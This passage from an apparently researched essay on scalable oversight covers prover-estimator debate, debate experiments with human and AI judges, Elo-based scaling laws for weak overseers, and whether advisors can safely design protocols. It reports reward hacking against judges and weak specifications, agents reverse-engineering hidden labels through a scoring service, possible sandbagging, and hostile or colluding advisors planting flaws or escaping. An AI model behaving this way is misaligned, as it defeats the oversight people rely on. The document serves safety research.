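Bob can also use his reply about the prime number against an honest argument. Suppose Alice's argument has 100 steps, all true and all necessary. Bob says that exactly one step is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He has given every step a 99% probability of being true, which is only one percentage point too low, but his claims together imply that the argument certainly fails. Alice can punish him for the one-point error, but that is a small penalty for denying a true conclusion.

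Stability excludes arguments like this one by requiring that small errors in the probabilities of the parts have only a limited effect on the main claim. The protocol needs this condition for completeness but not for soundness. If an argument is unstable, an honest Alice may score too low for training to reward her, so developers lose a useful answer. A dishonest Alice gains nothing from the instability, so the condition makes the protocol less useful without making it less safe.

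The main theorem in the paper's first version, from June 2025, contained an error in its definition of stability, which a July 2026 version corrected. The original definition used one fixed error size, ε. It assumed that every probability Bob gave was within ε of the truth whatever the earlier draws had been, and in the main theorem it required the main claim to move by less than half of ε. The corrected definition uses Bob's overall probability for each part and allows his errors to be linked in any way. It requires that, for any ε, if each part is off by at most ε, the main claim is off by at most ρ × ε.

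Bob's errors can distort his estimate of a claim much more when they are linked than when they are independent. Suppose a claim holds if at least two of three pieces of evidence are sound, and all three are. If Bob independently gives each piece a 90% chance of being sound, the claim fails only 2.8% of the time, so his error on the claim is smaller than his 10% error on each piece. If he instead gives each of the three possible pairs a 5% chance of being the unsound pair, each piece still has a 90% chance of being sound, but the claim fails 15% of the time. The original definition did not cover this case, because once one piece has come out unsound, Bob's probabilities for the other two are far from the truth.

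ρ is 1.5 for this majority of three, stays below 2 for larger majorities, and is 100 for the argument with 100 necessary steps. The weights on Alice's bets must grow by a factor of ρ in each round, and the reward she is guaranteed for honesty shrinks by the same factor. With ten levels of three-way majorities, she is guaranteed about 1/86 of the weight on the final bet. With ten levels of 100 necessary steps each, she is guaranteed only 1 part in 10^22, which is far too small to train on.

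The protocol is therefore a poor fit for ordinary mathematical proofs, in which every step has to be right. It works best for arguments that have several independent pieces of evidence for each judgment, so that the majority can be right even when an occasional piece is wrong. Someone still has to establish that the pieces are independent, and asking the human judge about each one separately can't show this. If three reports all relied on the same mistaken source, a majority vote would confirm the mistake. In that case a wrong assumption about the evidence does threaten safety, because the protocol would reward Alice for a false conclusion.

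Barnes, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She wanted a way to distinguish obfuscated arguments from long honest ones that the debaters can navigate. Under the protocol, debaters no longer gain from making obfuscated arguments, but they also no longer gain from making some of these honest ones.

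### An attempt to train the protocol

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report the first attempt to train language models in prover-estimator debate. Their debaters argued about multiple-choice questions on long passages, and a stronger model stood in for the human judge. They trained the estimator to give accurate probabilities and the prover to earn rewards, mostly using a one-billion-parameter model.

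The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear upward trend, and the prover barely changed from its starting point. In a sample debate from a larger, three-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave almost everything a probability near 50%.

Guan and Hou conclude that the protocol's incentives are structurally mismatched with what training can teach. The experiment doesn't really support such a broad conclusion. They acknowledge that they used small models and shallow debates and never tested an obfuscated argument. A model that can't break a claim into relevant parts can't take part in the debate, so it remains unclear how training would affect models with that ability.

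### When a debate helps a weak judge

Most experiments have used much simpler debates, in which two models exchange a few short arguments and the judge reads all of them. A common comparison is consultancy, where a single model argues for an answer without an opponent.

Two 2024 studies seemed to disagree about how much debate helps a weaker judge. Akbir Khan and colleagues gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't see, and found that debate helped both human and AI judges. They also found that stronger consultants made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often whether or not the consultants were right. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks and found that debate did not reliably beat asking the judge directly when the judge had the same information as the debaters. The gains in the first study may have come largely from debaters quoting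 useful evidence, a benefit that is less relevant to a principal who can see everything and still can't follow it.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied why debate succeeds or fails when nothing is hidden from the judge. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The researchers tested five pairings of debater and judge, scoring how well the judge recognised both right and wrong solutions. With the main prompts, debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in three pairings and made no measurable difference in the other two.

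In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking once a critic had spoken, taking its opinion on trust. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a principal could test both conditions before relying on a debate. Elasky and colleagues also found that a single critique provided almost all the benefit and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable.

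### People as judges

Human judges have their own beliefs, including about the AI. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told participants that a model was right most of the time but not always. In their first study, 192 people discussed difficult questions with a version of GPT-4 that was right on 75% of them. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate on the questions the model got wrong but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

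Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, report a more encouraging result from experiments with 507 people. The questions concerned little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half of the participants started with a false belief. Participants answered a question, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and answered again. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. When a single consultant replaced the debate, accuracy went from 51% to 49%.

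The improvement is real but modest, since guessing would score 50% and the debate group started below that. Combining several people's answers worked better. When Carro and colleagues weighted each person's vote by confidence, group accuracy rose from 46% to 65%. Letting the judges discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

AI judges gave mixed results. When the judges had no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after reading the debates, while that of the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%, about the level of guessing. Carro and colleagues also told models to hold false beliefs and found that debate seldom corrected them. That is weaker evidence, because a model told to believe something may keep following the instruction. Still, the results give little reason to assume that a trusted AI can replace a human judge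 just because debates help people.

### Training against a fixed judge

A debate that helps a judge today might stop working once the debaters have trained to win. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on mathematics problems by training a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family to convince a smaller Gemini model, which stayed fixed. The smaller model never saw the correct answers, which the researchers used for measurement.

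When the stronger model only presented solutions, it learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. Kenton and colleagues then trained the same model to play a critic as well, rewarding it for persuading the judge that a solution was wrong. The judge remained reliable for much longer, and accuracy didn't decline. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. The lack of a decline matters more than the small gain at the peak, because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

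The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards length. Limiting critiques to 150 words solved the problem, but it also prevented fuller explanations that might have helped. Kenton and colleagues think that training debaters without such restrictions will probably lead them to exploit the judge. They could see the critic doing so because they had the correct answers, which a principal consulting an AI about something she can't check would not have.

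### Whether people should read the arguments at all

Wyeth thinks people should not read debates between superintelligences. This fits his strict proof channel and his worry about what the wrong advice could do to the principal's mind. A second superintelligence is a safeguard only if it points out the other's manipulation, and that warning also comes from a mind the principal can't evaluate.

A principal has reason to read the debaters' arguments, because refusing every argument in ordinary language would rule out most of the questions she might want to ask. An opponent as capable as the AI making an argument is also better placed than she is to notice if it is misleading. Kenton and colleagues' results give this some support, since adding a critic protected the judge from a model that was learning to mislead it.

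But the same experiment needed a word limit to protect the judge from the critic. That judge's weakness for long answers was easy to discover, but people may have weaknesses that only a much more capable debater would find. None of these experiments used debaters anywhere near the level that worries Wyeth, so they can't show that his caution is unnecessary. Irving himself regards systematic errors in human judgment as a big problem for debate. If people consistently misjudge some kind of claim, both debaters may do better by appealing to the error than by correcting it.

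Prover-estimator debate is a partial compromise, because the human judges only one small claim at the end, without having to read the argument that led to it. This exposes the human to much less than a full debate does, although Alice still writes the claim and chooses which one the human sees.

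## How large a gap in ability one step can cover

In ARAD, Wyeth and Demski's chain of advisors, each advisor has to be only slightly smarter than its principal. To put a number on "slightly", researchers need a scale for ability and a way to test how often a weaker AI can successfully oversee a stronger one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) is probably the most direct attempt so far, and it measures ability with Elo, the rating system used in chess.

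### Rating overseers and their opponents

Engels and colleagues had language models play games in which one side is the overseer and the other tries to defeat the oversight. Every model played both roles against every other. The researchers then gave each model two ratings, one as overseer and one as opponent, choosing the values that best fitted this formula to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

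G is the overseer's rating, H is the opponent's, and p is the overseer's chance of winning. The overseer wins half the time if the ratings are equal, one game in eleven if it is 400 points behind, and ten in eleven if it is 400 points ahead.

To measure general ability, they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. They expected a model's rating in a game, E, to depend on its general ability, g, in three stages:

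- E = E₁ when g is below g₁, because the model can't play properly;
- E = E₁ + α(g − g₁) when g is between g₁ and g₂;
- E = E₂ when g is above g₂, because there is no better way to play.

The slope α is how many rating points a model gains in the game for each extra point of general ability. Toddlers playing chess are in the first stage, and perfect players of noughts and crosses are in the third.

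All three stages appeared in a simple counting game. Two players count to 21, each saying the next one to four numbers per turn, and whoever says "21" wins. The first player can always win by stopping at 1, 6, 11 and 16. The researchers asked models to write programs that play this game. Ratings were flat among the weakest models, rose with general ability, and levelled off once models had found the winning strategy. The weaker models fit the pattern less closely.

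### Success at a gap of 400 points

The main experiments used four games. In Debate, the overseer is the judge. In Mafia, five villagers are the overseers and try to work out which other player is secretly eliminating them. In Backdoor Code, the overseer tries to notice deliberate flaws in a program, and in Wargames, the overseer tries to keep control of an AI in a simulated crisis.

Engels and colleagues estimate that oversight across a gap of 400 points in general ability would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. These estimates assume that the overseer crosses the gap in the number of steps that works best. In their blog post, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, they add that the success rate falls to almost zero for gaps beyond about 1,000 points.

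Debate is an exception because its success rate levels off near 50%. A judge who guesses at random also gets 50%, so the 51.7% is barely better than chance. Random play almost never wins the other games, so a 10% success rate there shows some skill, but an overseer that fails 90% of the time is a poor safeguard.

A gap of 400 points is considerable, however, since it means that people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven. For ARAD, the trend as ability rises may matter more than the success rate at any one gap. In Debate, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters were no better at misleading them, though neither side improved much on one of the four sets of questions. In Mafia, both sides improved, but the overseers improved faster. In Backdoor Code, the opponents improved faster, mainly because stronger models completed the task more often, not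 because they were harder to catch.

Engels and colleagues conclude that a good oversight game should give the overseer a head start and reward extra ability more in the overseer than in the opponent. Proof checking is an extreme example, because a more able advisor is no better at getting a false theorem past a sound checker. The advisor's slope is therefore zero for that purpose. The gap in ability still matters when the advisor stays silent, because a more able advisor knows more facts it could withhold.

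### Splitting the gap into steps

Engels and colleagues also modelled a chain in which a trusted AI oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and every step has to succeed.

Suppose that both slopes are 1 and the general gap is 400 points. Let A be the lead that an overseer has in the game over an opponent of the same general ability. With n equal steps, each opponent is 400/n points more able than its overseer, so the overseer's lead in each step is

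A − 400/n

The formula for p gives the chance of winning with this lead, and raising that chance to the power n gives the chance that the whole chain succeeds.

In the first case, the original overseer and the final opponent start level at the game. The opponent needs its extra 400 points of general ability to match the overseer, so A is 400. In the second case, the final opponent starts 400 points ahead at the game, so A is 0.

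| Steps | Level start: each step | Level start: whole chain | Opponent 400 ahead: each step | Opponent 400 ahead: whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 76.0% | 57.7% | 24.0% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 82.3% | 55.7% | 31.7% | 3.2% |
| 4 | 84.9% | 52.0% | 36.0% | 1.7% |

Smaller steps always make each game easier, but the overseer must win more games. In the first case, one step gives an even contest, while two steps give the overseer a 200-point lead in each game, which more than makes up for having to win twice. A third step adds only 67 points to the lead, too little to make up for having to win a third game.

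In the second case, the overseer has no advantage over an equally able opponent. With a single step, it loses ten times for every win, so it succeeds one time in 11. With two steps, it loses about 3.16 times for every win in each, so its chance of winning both is one in (1 + 3.16)², or about one in 17. The square expands to 1 + 10 + 2 × 3.16, and the last term comes from the new ways to fail, by winning one step and losing the other. The researchers found that when both slopes equal 1, splitting the gap never helps an overseer without an advantage at equal ability.

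Smaller steps therefore do not always make a chain safer. Even in the first case, an opponent no more able than its overseer wins one game in eleven, so a chain of ten steps would succeed at most 39% of the time, however small the steps were. If the game strongly favours the overseer, the best step size approaches 400/ln 10, or about 174 points. The best chain across a gap of 1,500 points would then have nine steps.

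Under this model, an ARAD overseer would need a lead of roughly 600 points over an advisor smarter than itself in each of ten rounds to keep the risk per round within the 3% that Wyeth's guess allows. Engels and colleagues mention the US standard for nuclear reactors, which limits the chance of core damage to one in 10,000 a year. Matching that figure in a single step would take a lead of 1,600 points. A weaker party seems very unlikely to get that kind of lead by judging arguments or conversations, so ARAD needs a protocol that changes the game the two sides play.

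### Weaknesses in the measurement

Engels and colleagues ran most of their experiments between February and April 2025, on models that are now well out of date. The strongest was a version of GPT-4o, rated 1377, and the weakest was a small Llama model, rated 1103. The widest gap they could observe was 274 points, so every figure for a 400-point gap assumes that the fitted lines continue beyond that range. The Debate results also come from only 20 questions from each set.

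*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) explains why this sort of extrapolation can mislead. It studies a different quantity, the effort needed to bring a model up to a fixed safety standard. Suppose this effort is the sum of two terms, 100 × N^0.5 and N^1.5, where N is the model's size. Near N = 1 the first term dominates, and the total grows roughly like the square root of size. By N = 10,000 the second term dominates, and effort grows much faster than size. A line fitted to small models would miss the change. Canale found a hint of this in tests on open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The effort needed to correct risky stated attitudes grew more slowly than model size overall, but the gap between the two growth rates narrowed among the largest models.

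Another weakness is that the opponents in these games deceived their overseers because a prompt told them to. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that language models readily play deceptive characters, and that it is unclear whether this counts as strategic deception. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), an automatic lie detector caught deception almost perfectly when researchers had instructed two Llama models to deceive, but did little or no better than chance when the models deceived unprompted. The overseers in the four games judged what their opponents wrote or did, so this result may not apply to them. If it does, the estimated success rates are too high.

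Chatbot Arena ratings are a rough measure of general ability, since people may vote for a pleasant style. Engels and colleagues suggest that this could explain the irregular results among weaker models in the counting game. Language models are also better at some tasks than others, which a single rating doesn't capture. An advisor 100 points ahead in conversation could be much further ahead in cryptography.

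Finally, the chain model treats the steps as independent. In the two-step chain with a level start, each step succeeds 76% of the time. The whole chain could also succeed as often as 76% of the time if the same blind spot causes the failures in both steps, but it would succeed only 52% of the time if the failures never coincide. The researchers acknowledge that dependence between steps could make errors better or worse.

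They also tested only single steps, not chains of them. A chain requires more than winning each game, because beating an opponent does not make it trustworthy. A judge who picks the right side in a debate learns which answer is correct, but the debate doesn't make either debater more fit to oversee the next model. ARAD would fill this gap by training a successor to imitate the principal and advisor together, but the ratings don't measure whether that works.

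### Newer evidence on the size of the gap

No one seems to have replicated the work of Engels and colleagues with newer models. Canale's survey of how safety changes with scale still relies on it for the finding that oversight gets less successful as the gap grows. Several 2026 studies that approach the question in other ways suggest that the size of the gap is a poor guide to whether oversight will succeed unless one also knows the task.

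Elasky and colleagues measured how many problems each debater and judge could solve alone. In two of their programming pairings, the debater's solve rate exceeded the judge's by 8.5 and 8.7 percentage points. Compared with consultancy, debate improved the judge's verdicts by 14 points in the first pairing but made no measurable difference in the second. It also helped in a pairing on visual puzzles, where the debater solved 62.5% and the judge 12.5%. The critic's lead over the judge in checking answers was a better sign of whether debate would help than the gap in solve rates.

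Carro and colleagues chose AI judges that scored lower on benchmarks than the debaters. The gap was largest for people and small open models. People still became more accurate after reading the debates, but AI judges showed no comparable gain in most settings. Among the more capable judges, GPT-5.2 improved, while Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance.

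The gap can also matter on one test and not on another. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) used a second model to flag likely mistakes in a first model's answers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, a much stronger checker was no better than one of the same size from a different family. On TriviaQA, where models must recall facts without a list of options, stronger checkers did better.

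One reader of the ARAD proposal suggested making the principal a committee, to narrow the advisor's lead in ability. This might work with people, since Carro and colleagues got their most accurate human verdicts by combining votes. But with panels of three to seven AI judges, no method of combining their verdicts produced a significant improvement. In discussions among copies of the same model, outnumbered judges gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong.

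The best evidence for a chain comes from a setting without an adversary. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained strong models on answers from weaker ones. They used a small network to estimate, from the weak model's internal activity, which of its answers were right, and kept only those rated most likely to be right. In mathematics, training on answers from a teacher that solved about 4% of the test problems raised a larger student's score from 18.9% to 26.6%, close to the 27.4% it reached when trained on correct answers. When each student became the teacher of the next, the chain did better than training directly from the weakest model, and this advantage appeared as the students grew larger. The result shows that ability can be passed up a chain in small steps, but it doesn't show that control can be, because the teachers' mistakes weren't deliberate and the students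 weren't trying to exploit them.

### Bounding what an advisor can compute

A reliable limit on the gap would help only if developers could tell whether an advisor was within it. Wyeth's later doubts about ARAD start from this problem. In a note added to the proposal, he writes that he no longer thinks ARAD is a workable plan by itself, because much of a language model's computation may have taken place in pretraining, the first phase, in which it learns from a large amount of text.

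For example, suppose the principal chooses a function whose inputs are ten-digit numbers. Reversing it by trial and error can take ten billion attempts, too many for an advisor that has one second to answer. But if the advisor had computed the function for every input during training and stored the results, it could just look up the answer, and the principal would learn almost nothing from the one-second limit.

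She could defeat a stored table by mixing a random number, called a salt, into the function after training has ended. This doesn't help if training has taught the advisor a faster method, because the method will work with any salt. The attack on HAWK was a general method of this kind.

Wyeth's essay *Paradigms for computation* explains why theory offers so little help. He describes language models as learning offline how to learn online, so they are already very large before they start their intended work. He knows of no well-developed theory of what such a system can do in a limited time. For any problem and any fixed length of question, there is a circuit with all the answers built in. That circuit would usually be far too large to build, but Wyeth suspects that some compact circuits can do remarkable things for reasons that depend on mathematics centuries ahead of ours. Researchers can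 prove very little about what a circuit of a given size cannot do, so a neural network's size doesn't put a useful limit on its abilities.

*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) tested models with up to 14 billion parameters on problems that require several sequential steps. None could manage four or more steps without writing them down. A principal might therefore limit such an advisor by restricting how much of its reasoning it can write down, though the advisor could still use any shortcut it had already learned. The experiment does not show where the limit lies for larger models.

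Wyeth still considers ARAD useful as a simplified version of the alignment problem that theorists might make progress on. That seems fair, since theorists can assume a bound on the advisor, though anyone running the scheme would have to establish one.

### Ability that grows in use

Byrnes also pointed out that an AI's ability may change over time. Developers can't know how good an AI will be at cybersecurity until it has spent a long time studying the subject, and even then it may have new ideas while it is advising someone. If the engineer with the data centre tested her advisor before the first request, the result could be out of date by the fortieth. Byrnes noted that people keep learning too, so the gap could narrow as well as widen.

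If the advisor's weights are frozen, the operators can limit this growth by deleting its notes after each request, or by restoring a saved state as in rewindable proofs. But either method would also erase what it had learned about the engineer's software, which may be what makes its advice useful. Alternatively, they can let it learn and retest it at intervals, though those tests can only establish a minimum level of ability. Claude Mythos Preview at first refused to look for a better attack on AES, and a tester who stopped there would have rated it too low. An advisor that wanted to seem weaker could get the same low rating deliberately.

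## Whether a weaker AI can design the protocol and prove it safe

Wyeth thinks advisors only slightly smarter than people should be able to propose a protocol, within some constraints, and prove it safe themselves. He wouldn't give a superintelligence this job, because its protocol might be formally safe but still open to a side channel. For his claim to hold, the designer must be capable enough to produce the proof, but not capable enough to find a flaw that the proof misses and people overlook.

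Suppose the engineer with the data centre plans to have a stronger advisor repair her software as well as prove statements about it, and she asks her present advisor for a protocol. Producing one involves three tasks. The first is to invent the rules, for example that a repair may change at most 50 lines and must come with a proof. The second is to write the specification, perhaps that no accepted repair lets a program read a customer's files without permission. The third is to prove that the rules guarantee the specification. AI systems are now very good at writing proofs, less reliable at writing specifications, and almost untested at inventing protocols.

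### Proving

The length of a proof is no longer much of an obstacle. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, and its original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote the proof as 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

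Both projects started from proofs that people had already found. Axiom's agents worked from a blueprint, and *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) lists 31 human contributors. The agents did more than transcribe, though, since the project found a problem in one published argument and took another route around it.

Claude followed a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof. Its first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform that recorded which theorems depended on which, and from then on a researcher only occasionally told them what to do next.

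A weaker AI would have no existing proof to follow for a new protocol. That makes the job harder but probably not impossible, since recent AI-driven work on the Riemann hypothesis produced new mathematics, as Anthropic notes.

Security proofs are closer to what the engineer needs. *ShannonProver* (Ma, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) automates proofs in EasyCrypt, a proof assistant for cryptography. A human expert writes down the scheme, what would count as breaking it, and which problems the proof may assume are hard. The AI then splits the main theorem into smaller statements and tries to prove each one, changing the plan when an attempt fails.

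The system proved the encryption scheme MEE-CBC secure in two hours, which had taken experts a few weeks. For ChaCha20-Poly1305, which protects internet traffic, it took five hours and about $420, compared with an estimated few months of expert work. EasyCrypt includes the earlier proofs of both schemes as examples, so the models may have seen them in training. Even so, a principal with a precise theorem about a protocol of this size can reasonably hope that an AI will settle it within days.

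Ma and colleagues also took a precaution that she could copy. Their system couldn't change the main theorem or the definitions, and it could add new material only in a marked part of the file. It therefore couldn't make its task easier by weakening the statement or slipping in an assumption.

### Writing the specification

Anthropic checked Claude's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem against one already in Lean's main library. The theorem fits on one line, but most specifications are longer and there is nothing to check them against. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, treats specification and proof as separate bottlenecks. He cites a project to formalise a result by the mathematician Peter Scholze, in which a team of experts spent a month translating just the statement of one key theorem.

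Tan trained language models to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks each program against its specification. The share of the available reward that the models earned rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but he found that they were often exploiting weak specifications instead of solving the problems. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. After Tan removed the tasks with weak specifications and changed the training method, the pass rate on a refined set of tasks rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. The models didn't need hostile goals to exploit the loopholes, because they were rewarded for passing the verifier and the loopholes were an easy way to pass.

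AI systems have improved at writing formal descriptions of security protocols. *CrypFormBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from the GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 generation, and the best scored 48.7 out of 100. Most could explain a formal description or fill in its gaps, but they struggled to write one from scratch.

*MASTA* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a newer system, does this from a description in ordinary language. Its AI agents write both a formal model of a protocol and the security goals it should meet. Tamarin, an automatic verifier, then searches for attacks by someone who controls the network. The researchers tested it on ten known protocols and 139 altered versions, and planted security flaws in 38 of these.

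MASTA detected all 38 flaws, but on average only about 70% of its security goals matched those in the expert models, even though a template fixed the form of each goal. Two general coding agents running on stronger models did worse, at 59% and 64%.

The perfect detection score doesn't count false alarms, so a badly wrong model in which every goal failed would also have flagged all 38. Wrongly concluding that a protocol is secure is more dangerous for a principal than a false alarm. This can happen if an error in the AI's model stops the protocol from ever running, because then no run can be insecure and Tamarin will report that the security goals hold. Xiao and colleagues therefore gave less credit to proofs that were much shorter than the experts' proofs. MASTA scored 0.567 out of 1 on this measure, which also checked whether Tamarin reached the same verdicts.

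*Confidence-Guided Protocol IR for LLM-Aided Security Protocol Modeling* (2026) also warns that a generated model may pass verification and still misrepresent the protocol. It proposes that the AI first write a structured draft for a person to review. The draft sets out the choices that matter for security, such as what each party knows at the start and which secrets an attacker may have stolen. This would help the engineer if her advisor makes honest mistakes, but a hostile advisor could draw her attention to the wrong choices.

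Tan's results suggest a safer use for the advisor. The engineer writes the specification herself and asks the advisor for a set of rules that satisfies it but is plainly useless or harmful. She can recognise such rules when she sees them and close the loophole in the specification. If the advisor finds none, she learns little, as in any other case where it reports no problem.

### Inventing the rules

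Software can delete a proof as soon as it has checked it, so the motives of whoever wrote the proof hardly matter. But the principal has to run the protocol, so an advisor that designs it keeps some influence over her even after the proof passes.

ShannonProver and MASTA worked on protocols and schemes that people had designed. The nearest evidence on whether AI can invent them comes from a different kind of research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 to find ways of training a strong model with only a weaker model's labels. The score was 0 if the strong model did no better than the weaker one, and 1 if it matched its performance when trained on correct answers. For example, if the weaker model gets 60% and training on correct answers gives 80%, a result of 75% scores 0.75.

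Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. They tried some ideas that people might not have. One method, which scored 0.75, kept the training examples whose weak labels best fitted the strong model's own grouping of similar examples.

People supplied the problem, the models, the data, the scoring system and working versions of the known methods. They also gave each agent a different, loosely described direction to explore. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on the same few ideas and made slower progress.

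The inventions were less successful elsewhere. The best one also worked on mathematics and coding tasks, while another worked on mathematics but failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they applied it badly, but a principal would have the same problem with a protocol that had worked only in small trials.

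The agents also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. They had to submit their answers to a remote service, which held the correct labels and returned only an overall score. Although the service worked as intended, some agents used the score to work out the correct labels by changing one answer, resubmitting the set and checking whether the score rose. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was extremely tight, at around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

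This counts against Wyeth's claim, which requires a designer that can write the proof but can't find leaks that people miss. These agents found such leaks with no apparent intent to cause harm. Claude Mythos Preview likewise found a weakness in HAWK that two years of expert review had missed. The range of ability in which an AI is useful as a designer and still safe may be very narrow, and current models may already be past it.

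However, the agents could try things on a live system and see at once what worked, whereas a hostile designer would have to plant a flaw in advance, hide it from people looking for one, and rely on a different AI to use it. The researchers also caught the cheating, and they say understanding the agents' methods took much less time than inventing them would have. They expect this to get harder if developers reward AI researchers only for results.

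### Choosing among safe designs

Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of the protocols that satisfy the engineer's specification have a serious flaw outside the formal model. All of these protocols, including the flawed ones, have valid proofs. If she picks one at random, she has a 1% chance of getting a flawed one.

Now suppose a hostile designer examines 1,000 such protocols, whose flaws are independent of one another, and recommends a flawed one if it can. The chance that it finds at least one is

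1 − 0.99^1000 ≈ 99.996%

If it has only ten designs to choose from, the chance is

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6%

The proof is equally valid in every case, so checking it doesn't reduce the risk.

A less capable designer would overlook many of the flaws. If it recognises only one in ten, it has about a 63% chance of finding a flaw it can use among 1,000 designs, but only a 1% chance among ten. So a weak designer is safer than a strong one, as Wyeth says, but its weakness gives little protection if it can search through many designs.

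Real designs are not independent. A thousand small variations on one protocol would share most of their flaws, so searching through them would help the designer less. But a capable designer wouldn't need to search if it could build a flaw in deliberately. The 1% figure is only illustrative, since nobody knows the true share of flawed designs.

### Collusion between advisors

A flaw in the protocol would mainly help the stronger advisor that works under it, so the weaker advisor that designs the protocol would need some reason to add one.

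Wyeth already considers a trade between the two advisors. The weaker advisor might recommend a convincing but insecure protocol, or steer the principal into a position where consulting the stronger advisor seems to be her only option. In return, it would hope to benefit once the stronger advisor was free.

Byrnes thought this understated the problem, because advisors with the same misaligned goal wouldn't need to trade. Each would gain if any of them manipulated the principal or escaped.

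Wyeth replied that the two AIs were very unlikely to share a goal, since each would come from a separate training run. He had meant "trade" to include escaping together, which would also require an agreement because the weaker AI would probably be at a disadvantage afterwards. This agreement looks hard to make, since the weaker AI could not hold the stronger one to its promise.

Separate training runs are a weaker safeguard than Wyeth suggests. They make it unlikely that two advisors share a goal that arose by chance. But advisors in a chain would probably learn from much the same text, through similar methods, with rewards for the same kind of work. If that shared training tends to produce a particular unwanted goal, it could do so at every level.

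Eric Drexler, who has long argued for building AI systems out of many limited parts, is more optimistic. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he argues that developers can readily prevent collusion, even among superintelligent question-answering systems. Collusion is harder when there are many different systems, their communication is limited, they can't observe each other's actions, their decisions are one-off, and a single defector can spoil the plan.

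ARAD satisfies only some of these conditions. The protocol limits communication, but only the designer and the advisor above it would need to collude. The chain also repeats the same kind of decision in every round. Drexler adds that common knowledge of the situation makes collusion easier, and advisors trained on public text may well have read Wyeth and Demski's proposal.

Drexler proposes adding critics with different training and opposing objectives. Any one of these critics could expose the plot. This works well for flaws that a critic can demonstrate, because the principal can then see the flaw for herself. It doesn't help with a flaw that only the strongest AI in the system can recognise.

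### Constraints on design advice, and their price

The principal should write the specification herself and lock it before any advisor starts work, as Ma and colleagues did, because an advisor that wrote it would choose what the proof guarantees. Writing it takes a lot of slow expert work, and she may make mistakes.

Locking the specification may also block a good protocol. Ma and colleagues point out that experts often discover the definitions they need only while writing the proof, when some step turns out to be hard to state. But if the engineer revises the specification whenever her advisor fails to find a proof, the advisor can influence the revisions by choosing when to fail. She could allow changes only for reasons she can check without the advisor.

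Designs should come from a short list that the advisor didn't write, since a hostile advisor could fill the list with flawed ones. Even then, the advisor has some control if it supplies the proofs. Suppose the engineer lists ten designs and adopts whichever one the advisor proves safe. The advisor can supply a proof for a flawed design and withhold proofs for the other nine, which brings the risk back to 9.6%.

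She can reduce this risk by requiring proofs for several designs and then rolling a die to choose among them. If a share f of designs is flawed, the list has n designs and she requires at least k proofs, the chance that she adopts a flawed one is at most

f × n / k

With ten designs and five required proofs, this comes to 2%. If she requires all ten, it falls to 1%, the same as for a random pick, because the advisor can no longer affect which design she gets by staying silent. But if even one design is too difficult to prove, she is left with no protocol. If she then tries again with a new list, the advisor gets another chance.

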